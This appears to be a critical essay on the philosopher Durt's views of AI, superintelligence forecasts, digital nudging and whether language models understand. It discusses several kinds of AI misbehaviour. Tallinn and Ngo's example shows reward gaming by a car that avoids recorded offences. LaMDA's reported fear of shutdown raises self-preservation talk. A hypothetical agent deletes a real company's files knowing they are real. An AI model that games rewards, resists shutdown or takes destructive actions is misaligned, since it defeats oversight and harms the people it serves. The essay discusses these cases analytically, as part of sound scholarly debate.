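In the chapter, Durt expects AI to disrupt human life more deeply than earlier technologies because it adapts so closely to what people mean and experience. He does not expect AI to develop consciousness or a will, and he treats forecasts of superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human intelligence) as speculation.

Durt says most about hopes and warnings about AI in an essay on digital technology and human orientation, which appeared in Mueller and Stegmaier's *How Does the Digitization of Our World Change Our Orientation?* (2023). He contrasts enthusiasts such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who hopes that people will become immortal by saving their minds on hard drives, with those who warn of human extinction, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Durt argues that both sides assume machines are on the way to a general mind like the human one. He describes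 speculation about a "singularity", when machine intelligence outgrows human control, as science fiction.

Part of Durt's evidence is a history of failed predictions. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Durt complains that when such dates pass, believers choose later ones: "Every not is understood as a not yet." He is also unimpressed by a survey to which 170 of 549 people responded, and he puts the word "experts" in quotation marks.

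He also has an explanation for belief in the singularity, which goes back to his dissertation. If the world is fundamentally mathematical, as people have thought since Galileo, it seems obvious that a powerful enough computer could reproduce everything in it, including the mind, and the only open question is when. This may well explain why some people find the singularity so plausible, but a belief can have a dubious history and still be true. The failed forecasts also don't show that what Minsky and others predicted is impossible, only that they were overconfident about dates.

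In the same part of the Cambridge handbook, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo take a different approach to AI risk. They want developers to build "delegate AIs", which have no goals of their own but can perform any task that people give them. According to the summary of their chapter by Voeneky and colleagues (2022) in the handbook's introduction, the obstacle is that AI systems often learn to game the signal that rewards them during training. For example, a car that earns points for short journeys and loses them for recorded traffic offences could learn to stop only where an offence would be recorded.

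Tallinn and Ngo therefore call for continuous, high-quality supervision, such as having people evaluate the reasons an AI system gives for its choices. Since people cannot check everything, Tallinn and Ngo suggest training AI systems to produce the reward signals for more advanced ones.

This problem can arise even if the machine has no consciousness or will. The car that rolls past the stop sign is dangerous even though it does not want to deceive anyone. Durt's own distinction supports this. If a machine can reach an intelligent solution without understanding the task, it can also reach a harmful one without understanding the harm, and a more capable machine could do more harm. His objection applies to people who fear AI because they imagine it as a kind of person, but it does not weaken the case for supervision.

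### Common sense and small changes

Durt also had a more practical reason for doubting that general AI was near. In 2022 he wrote that AI systems had "obvious troubles" with meaning, reasoning and common-sense knowledge, and that they failed to recognize things when the input changed slightly. Stickers on a stop sign were a standard example at the time. In the orientation essay he added that the technology seemed to "hit a wall" with general capabilities. He cited the same June 2018 *New York Times* article for both the troubles and the wall, though it was already old for such a fast-moving field.

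According to Durt, the systems fail when inputs are changed because they rely on correlations in data and usually don't do what people do when they recognise something. A change that a driver would hardly notice can therefore mislead a self-driving car. This may explain why a machine's mistakes look strange to people, but it doesn't imply a limit on how rare engineers can make them.

The remark about common sense became outdated sooner. Durt noted that a conversation may require common sense, and chatbots were soon holding long conversations. This weakens his doubts about general AI more than his account of what AI is, because he had acknowledged in the same chapter that a system that only handles symbols might simulate the behaviour of someone who understands.

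### Search engines, nudges and puppets

Durt wrote the orientation essay for a competition held by the Hodges Foundation for Philosophical Orientation in Nashville. According to the preface by Reinhard Mueller, one of the volume's editors, the foundation received thirteen qualifying entries and gave Durt third prize, worth 10,000 dollars. "Orientation" is the German philosopher Werner Stegmaier's term for how people find their way in a new situation, such as a strange city or a change of career.

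Digital technology both helps and interferes with this. Someone searching online for a pair of boots needs the most relevant results, while the search engine company earns money when she clicks on an advertisement. The results are still fairly useful, so she may not notice how far they serve someone else. Durt compares the internet to a drive on which businesses have paid for the street signs and the street itself is different for every driver. Even a driver who obeyed every sign could end up where someone else wanted her to go.

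Much of the influence works through "nudges", small changes that make one choice a little easier. Economists first used the word for help with things people want to do anyway, as when a canteen puts the fruit within easy reach. Durt argues that nudging easily turns into manipulation, because the person who designs a nudge and the person who receives it seldom have exactly the same interests. Algorithms can nudge each of millions of users differently and adjust the nudge while the user is still deciding.

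Durt expected the next step to come from virtual and augmented reality, where a company controls the whole setting and no longer depends on explicit commands. The company can measure a user's pulse or reaction time, treat any movement as a signal, or predict what she will want before she asks. He therefore took Facebook's plans for a "metaverse", a shared virtual world, very seriously. *How the Digital Transformation Changes Our Orientation* (2022), FRIAS's announcement of a talk he gave on the essay that July, also presents AI as a technology "increasingly designed to intelligently alter human experience and thought".

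Durt is convincing about the incentives, but his case for the size of the effect is weaker because he gives no figures for how far nudges change what people do. He also goes beyond his evidence when he writes that algorithms amplified extremist political groups more than moderate views. The headline of the *Guardian* report he cites is about right-wing politicians and news outlets, which is a different comparison. His focus on headsets also led him to overlook the simpler route of text conversation. In the same essay, he wrote that language models had "very limited success" in holding meaningful conversations. Once they could hold them, a company could respond to each user's wishes and ways of reasoning through text, without a headset.

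The essay ends with a risk that Durt calls "existential for humanity as we know it". People may come to live in a digital world that serves the interests of a few humans, who distract, deceive and control everyone else. He says the same technology could instead improve how people think and decide, and that the outcome is up to us. Durt uses "existential" differently from Bostrom, whose use of the word covers human extinction. In Durt's scenario, people survive but lose much of their ability to find their own way.

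His German publications return to the theme in increasingly strong terms. In 2024 he contributed a chapter to the collection *Digitale Lebenswelt*, with a title that goes from the mathematization of nature to the "intelligent" manipulation of the human horizon of meaning and experience. Durt himself put "intelligent" in quotation marks, which fits his view that the machine needs no understanding for this manipulation. TUM lists another chapter for 2026, in a handbook on the philosophy of digitality that Noller edited with Karoline Reinhardt. The chapter's title includes the human being among the things being digitalized and ends with "der Mensch als Marionette einer Maschine" (the human as the puppet of a machine).

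The orientation essay suggests that the puppet image need not imply a machine with a will, which Durt had dismissed as science fiction. In that essay, he follows Anders in using "machine" for the whole world organised as a system of information, in which people are parts. Such a machine could control people without wanting anything, while the companies and governments that run pieces of it pursue their own aims.

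## Language models: the argument with Froese and Fuchs, and its revision (2023–2026)

During the Covid pandemic, the cognitive scientist Tom Froese and his colleagues surveyed a large number of people about what they were going through. Froese works in the Embodied Cognitive Science Unit of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology in Japan. One question asked about experiences that "seemed strange or unfamiliar". GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI, produced a typical-looking answer that described growing anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus, in the voice of someone who had never felt anything like them before.

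Durt, Froese and Fuchs (2023) begin *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* with this answer and remark on how easily we can identify with the supposed participant. They give only this example and don't report whether readers could tell it from real answers. The answer is also quite bland, repeating the question's phrase about strange and unfamiliar experiences twice and adding few details. This suits their later argument that people, too, often write in ready-made phrases.

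The paper first appeared in April 2023, when Durt gave his address as FRIAS in Freiburg. In November he deposited a revision with a Heidelberg address and a milder title, *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*. In the first version, Durt and colleagues wrote that a model of language use is also a model of meaning, though a partial and distorted one. In the revision, Durt, Froese and Fuchs (2023) say that it captures the "statistical contours" of how people make sense of things, and therefore only some aspects of meaning. They also corrected the first version's attribution of Husserl's *Logical Investigations* to Wittgenstein.

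TUM lists a 2024 chapter with the same main title, in the collection *Phenomenologies of the Digital Age*, by Durt and Fuchs without Froese.

### Old objections to AI

Durt, Froese and Fuchs accept that technical progress has made some classic objections to AI obsolete, including one from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley. Marvin Minsky had expected that a few million facts about objects would give a computer common sense. Dreyfus replied that the real difficulty was knowing which facts mattered in a given situation. For example, someone whose oven breaks an hour before guests arrive should think of takeaway food, not the oven's weight.

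GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, often produced the relevant fact. Durt and colleagues say that language models seem, in a practical sense, to know what is relevant in many situations, and they see no reason to doubt that the models will improve. In 2018, Durt still thought that intricate text exchanges might be harder to automate than a robot's humanlike behaviour.

Many of the old objections assumed that nothing could produce meaningful language without understanding it. This assumption seemed to explain why computers were bad at conversation, but once they became good at conversation, it implied that they understood. Durt, Froese and Fuchs therefore give up the assumption, which is the most important step in the paper. They can accept that a model writes well and still deny that it understands, but they can no longer use its mistakes as evidence that it doesn't.

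Durt, Froese and Fuchs list mistakes that models then made, such as losing the thread of a long story. They expected such failures to become harder, and often impossible, to detect, which was a better forecast than Durt's earlier ones. They add that machines had already passed the Turing test in some form "in the wild", because even some experts believed that the models understood. They conclude that passing the test would explain "nothing" about how a machine produces its text.

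### Gloves and collages

Their own explanation begins with how people speak. A woman who says "The trouble with my brother is" may not yet know how the sentence will end. Her opening makes some continuations natural and rules out others, and she usually finds the next words without searching for them. As she goes on, she learns more exactly what she wants to say.

The authors compare language to a glove. The movements of the fingers have shaped the glove, and its shape now guides the fingers. The glove stands for what the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure called *langue*, language as a shared system, and the moving fingers for *parole*, what people actually say. Each new use can change the system slightly, and the system makes some things easier to say than others.

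Writing preserves part of this shape. People who write about funerals tend to use words like "condolences" and "wreath" close together, in typical phrases and situations. A model trained on enough text picks up such patterns. It can write a letter of condolence without having been to a funeral, because the people who wrote the texts had been to funerals and the person who reads the letter knows what grief is.

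The authors also compare human writing and model output to a collage, a new picture made from pieces of old ones. It can be hard to tell from a collage whether someone arranged the pieces thoughtfully or mechanically. The comparison also helps explain why models make things up. A made-up reference may combine a real journal, a common surname and a likely title, and look right because each piece is familiar.

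This is a plausible account of why statistics about text work so well. But Durt, Froese and Fuchs also want to show that people produce language differently from models, and their description of speech supports this less than they think. They say that words come "without conscious control" and that each one narrows the choice of the next, which is similar to how a model predicts text. They answer that in people, preconscious processes interact with conscious experience. That is true, but if a model can write a sensible letter without any experience, we still need to know what experience contributes to the letter.

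### A computer's fear of death

In 2022 a Google engineer came to believe that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. When asked what it was afraid of, LaMDA produced an answer that began "I've never said this out loud before" and described a "very deep fear" of being shut down. Google dismissed the engineer soon afterwards.

Durt and colleagues point out that films have long depicted computers as afraid of being shut down. In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL pleads with the astronaut who is shutting it down. They think a model with access to enough text is likely to reproduce this cliché when someone asks about its fears. The confessional opening makes the cliché harder to notice, because people usually say such things only when something matters to them or when they are lying skillfully. They also cite an earlier work by Froese, which holds that a machine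 can break or stay off permanently but cannot literally die.

Durt, Froese and Fuchs compare the engineer to someone who sees an empty glove moving and assumes there is a hand in it. They find the mistake understandable, because until recently a complex text nearly always had a human author and readers were right to assume one. They therefore distinguish understanding what a text means from understanding it as something that someone wanted to say. For example, anyone who reads "Thank you for your visit" on a car park ticket understands the words without taking them as something that someone wanted to say.

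The cliché in LaMDA's answer is a good reason not to treat the answer as evidence of fear, but it is not evidence that LaMDA had no fear. Frightened people also use stock phrases, and Durt, Froese and Fuchs say that much of what people say and write is cliché. To conclude that LaMDA had no fear, they need a separate argument about what it takes to feel anything.

Durt has kept working on authorship. In 2025 he wrote that readers still consider what an author intended, whether or not they are justified. TUM also lists a 2026 "Interview on AI and Authorship" but does not name an interviewer or a place of publication.

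### From a Berlin workshop to a special issue

On 29 and 30 August 2024, Durt held a workshop at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin on language models and the patterns of human language use. He organised it with the philosophers Anna Strasser and Sybille Krämer and the computer scientist Bettina Berendt. The idea came from a group Durt heads within the German Society for Philosophy, which works on the philosophical foundations of the digital.

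Durt and Krämer wrote the introduction to a 2025 special issue of the journal *Philosophy & Digitality*, most of whose articles began as talks at the workshop. By then Durt was at TUM, though the university's page gives no starting date. In the introduction, Durt and Krämer write that most contributors see no need to credit the models with mental capacities. They ask instead how the models can take part in human language without such capacities.

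The contributors to the issue treat the idea that models process statistical patterns as "the starting point rather than a conclusion", so their agreement adds little to the case against machine understanding. Two of them, Hadi Asghari and Filip Biały, come closer to the view that models understand. They tested whether seven models could recall theories of justice, apply them and reflect on them. One model did this with sophistication, while others gave confused or generic answers. Asghari and Biały suggest that models may have internal maps of concepts that let them reason about new cases, but still consider this fundamentally different from human understanding.

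### Context and co-text

Durt's own article in the issue, *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding and Large Language Models* (2025), is his most careful statement on language models. He argues that people have confused two things that are both called "context". Co-text, a term he takes from linguistics, is the text surrounding a word. Context in the broad sense includes co-text as well as the situation, the people involved, their history and culture, and the world they live in.

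"This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm. Sometimes the co-text, such as the next sentence, is enough to tell which. At other times one has to know that the speaker has just spent an hour complaining about the paper over lunch. If somebody writes that down, it becomes co-text too. Durt thinks people could never write down all such context, because there is too much of it and it is too different from text.

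A language model works on numbers that represent tokens, the pieces into which software divides text, and on relations between them. Durt therefore holds that it has only co-text to work with. This also clarifies why he disagrees with distributional semantics, the theory that we can learn a word's meaning from the words that occur around it. As the linguist J. R. Firth put it in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!" Durt agrees that this company carries information about meaning, but says the theory wrongly treats one part of language use as the whole.

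### How to learn the word "shehnai"

Christopher Manning, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, made one of the best arguments for the opposite view in 2022. He argued that meaning comes in degrees and consists partly of connections between words. Someone who has held a shehnai, an Indian wind instrument, has a reasonable idea of what the word means, and someone who has also heard one knows more. But a person who has only been told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe knows something too, because the word is now connected to India, reeds and music. Language models learn a great many of these connections, so according to Manning they learn meanings.

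Durt accepts that understanding comes in degrees and that people can learn a word from a definition or a story. He objects that the person in the example already knows what an oboe is, or at least what music is. Her case would be like the model's only if she didn't understand any other words either. She would then know that "shehnai" often occurs near "oboe" and "reed", but those words would mean as little to her as "shehnai". A reader who knows no Chinese doesn't come to understand a Chinese book by learning which characters tend to go together.

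He also asks how people begin to learn language. Babies understand something of what others are doing before they know any words, and a child who learns the word "cat" has usually already met something furry that moves, so one example may be enough to learn the word.

This defeats Manning's inference. People can learn meaning through connections between words, but it doesn't follow that a machine can, because people already have a lot to draw on. Durt's own conclusion that models understand nothing is harder to establish. The imagined reader without any language resembles the man in Searle's Chinese Room, and in 2018 Durt complained that Searle's story led people to take an impossible rulebook for granted. In 2025 he says only the theoretical possibility matters. But it is difficult to imagine what someone would know after mastering all the relations between words in billions of pages, and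 we can't infer much about it from the fact that we would learn nothing from a shelf of Chinese books.

### Neither parrots nor robots

Durt also disagrees with some people who share his view that models do not understand. In 2021, Emily Bender and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" because the models put together pieces of text without regard to meaning. Durt replies that the word "parrot" leaves out what most needs explaining, which is that a model combines patterns in new ways to answer a new question, instead of repeating what it has heard as a parrot does. If someone asks for a recipe using leeks, half a tin of chickpeas and no oven, the model can produce one that nobody has written before.

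Durt thinks the parrot view usually comes from the theory that words get their meaning by referring to things in the world. On this theory, the obvious way to give a model meaning is to connect it to a camera and a pair of arms. Durt rejects this too, because a camera would only give the model more numbers to relate to other numbers, which is more co-text. Words also do much more than name things. A promise, for instance, creates a new obligation rather than referring to an existing one.

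The second point is right. The first leads Durt to count even a video file as text once a model processes it. It also raises the problem with the self-driving car again, since a brain gets only nerve signals. Durt says things matter to a baby before it can speak, but he does not explain in the article why they could never matter to a robot.

Froese's remark that a machine cannot die suggests a better reason for denying that sensors supply meaning than the claim that they supply only co-text. A living being has to eat and avoid injury to stay alive, so sugar or a hot stove means something to it even if it has no word for either. Varela's bacteria were an example of this in the 2017 volume. In contrast, someone can recharge a robot a year after its battery runs down, and nothing is lost. This argument would still leave open whether everything that understands must be alive.

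### What counts as use

The most serious challenge to Durt comes from people who agree with him that meaning has to do with use. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), a commentary for *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, mentions a five-year-old who speaks very well but couldn't diagram a sentence or say what makes one ungrammatical. The commentary says "What counts is use!" and cites a 2025 experiment by Jones and Bergen as evidence that a model can use language well enough to pass the Turing test.

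That argument is about linguists who demand a particular kind of grammatical knowledge, but it also challenges Durt's position. If meaning comes from use, and a model uses words correctly in almost any conversation, it is not obvious what the model lacks. Durt replies that Wittgenstein's "use" covers what people do with words as well as the words themselves. In Wittgenstein's example, the builder's assistant has to bring the slab. Similarly, a five-year-old who asks for juice is thirsty and will complain if she gets milk.

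This reply was stronger when models only wrote text. An AI agent, a model connected to software that carries out its commands, can order a slab, pay for it and write to the supplier if it arrives broken. Each command is still text, so Durt can say that the model itself only turns co-text into other co-text. But the supplier sends a real slab, and the model's next step depends on what happened. Saying that the system "only has text" then reflects where we draw its boundary more than what it can do.

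Durt also writes that it makes no fundamental difference to a model whether its data come from sensors or are synthetic. An agent whose instructions wrongly say that it is working in a simulation might delete a real company's files. This would not necessarily confirm Durt's claim, because a person with the same instructions could make the same mistake, and both could discover it from clues such as an angry email from a customer. The email would be co-text for the model, but the model might still draw the right conclusion from it.

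Durt's view would fit better with an agent that deleted the files after learning they were real, even though it said, when asked, that deleting them would be harmful. One could say that the agent produced the sentence about harm but lacked the meaning that sentence has for people, though many people also do what they know is harmful.

### New mathematics

Mathematics is a different kind of test. For example, a model might prove a new theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

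Durt can say that the model recombined patterns from mathematical texts. In a sense this must be true, since every proof, including those people write, combines known symbols and rules in a new order. But almost all such combinations prove nothing of interest, and calling this recombination doesn't explain how the model found one that does. Developers also train models by rewarding answers that a program has checked, so the patterns in these models come partly from what worked and not only from what people wrote. Durt mentions further training for correct output in a single sentence, and his account needs more than that here.

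Readers also contribute less to a Lean proof than they did to GPT-3's answer in the pandemic survey, which sounded right partly because they filled in what it is like to be anxious. A Lean proof is correct without readers filling in anything. People still have to say what the theorem means, care whether it is true, and check that the statement in Lean is the one they had in mind.

None of this refutes Durt, because his thesis doesn't rule out any capability. He asks how far work on co-text can make up for missing context, and he sets no limit. That was wise, since earlier philosophers who set limits were proved wrong. But it also means that no achievement of a machine could count against his denial of understanding, so he has to say what would. In 2014 he had argued that even a word like "pain" needs criteria that other people can learn. The same should hold for "understanding". If the criteria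 are good answers and new proofs, some models now meet them. If they include having a living body and growing up among other people, models fail them, but then Durt has to show why a word we mostly apply based on what people say and do should depend on those things.
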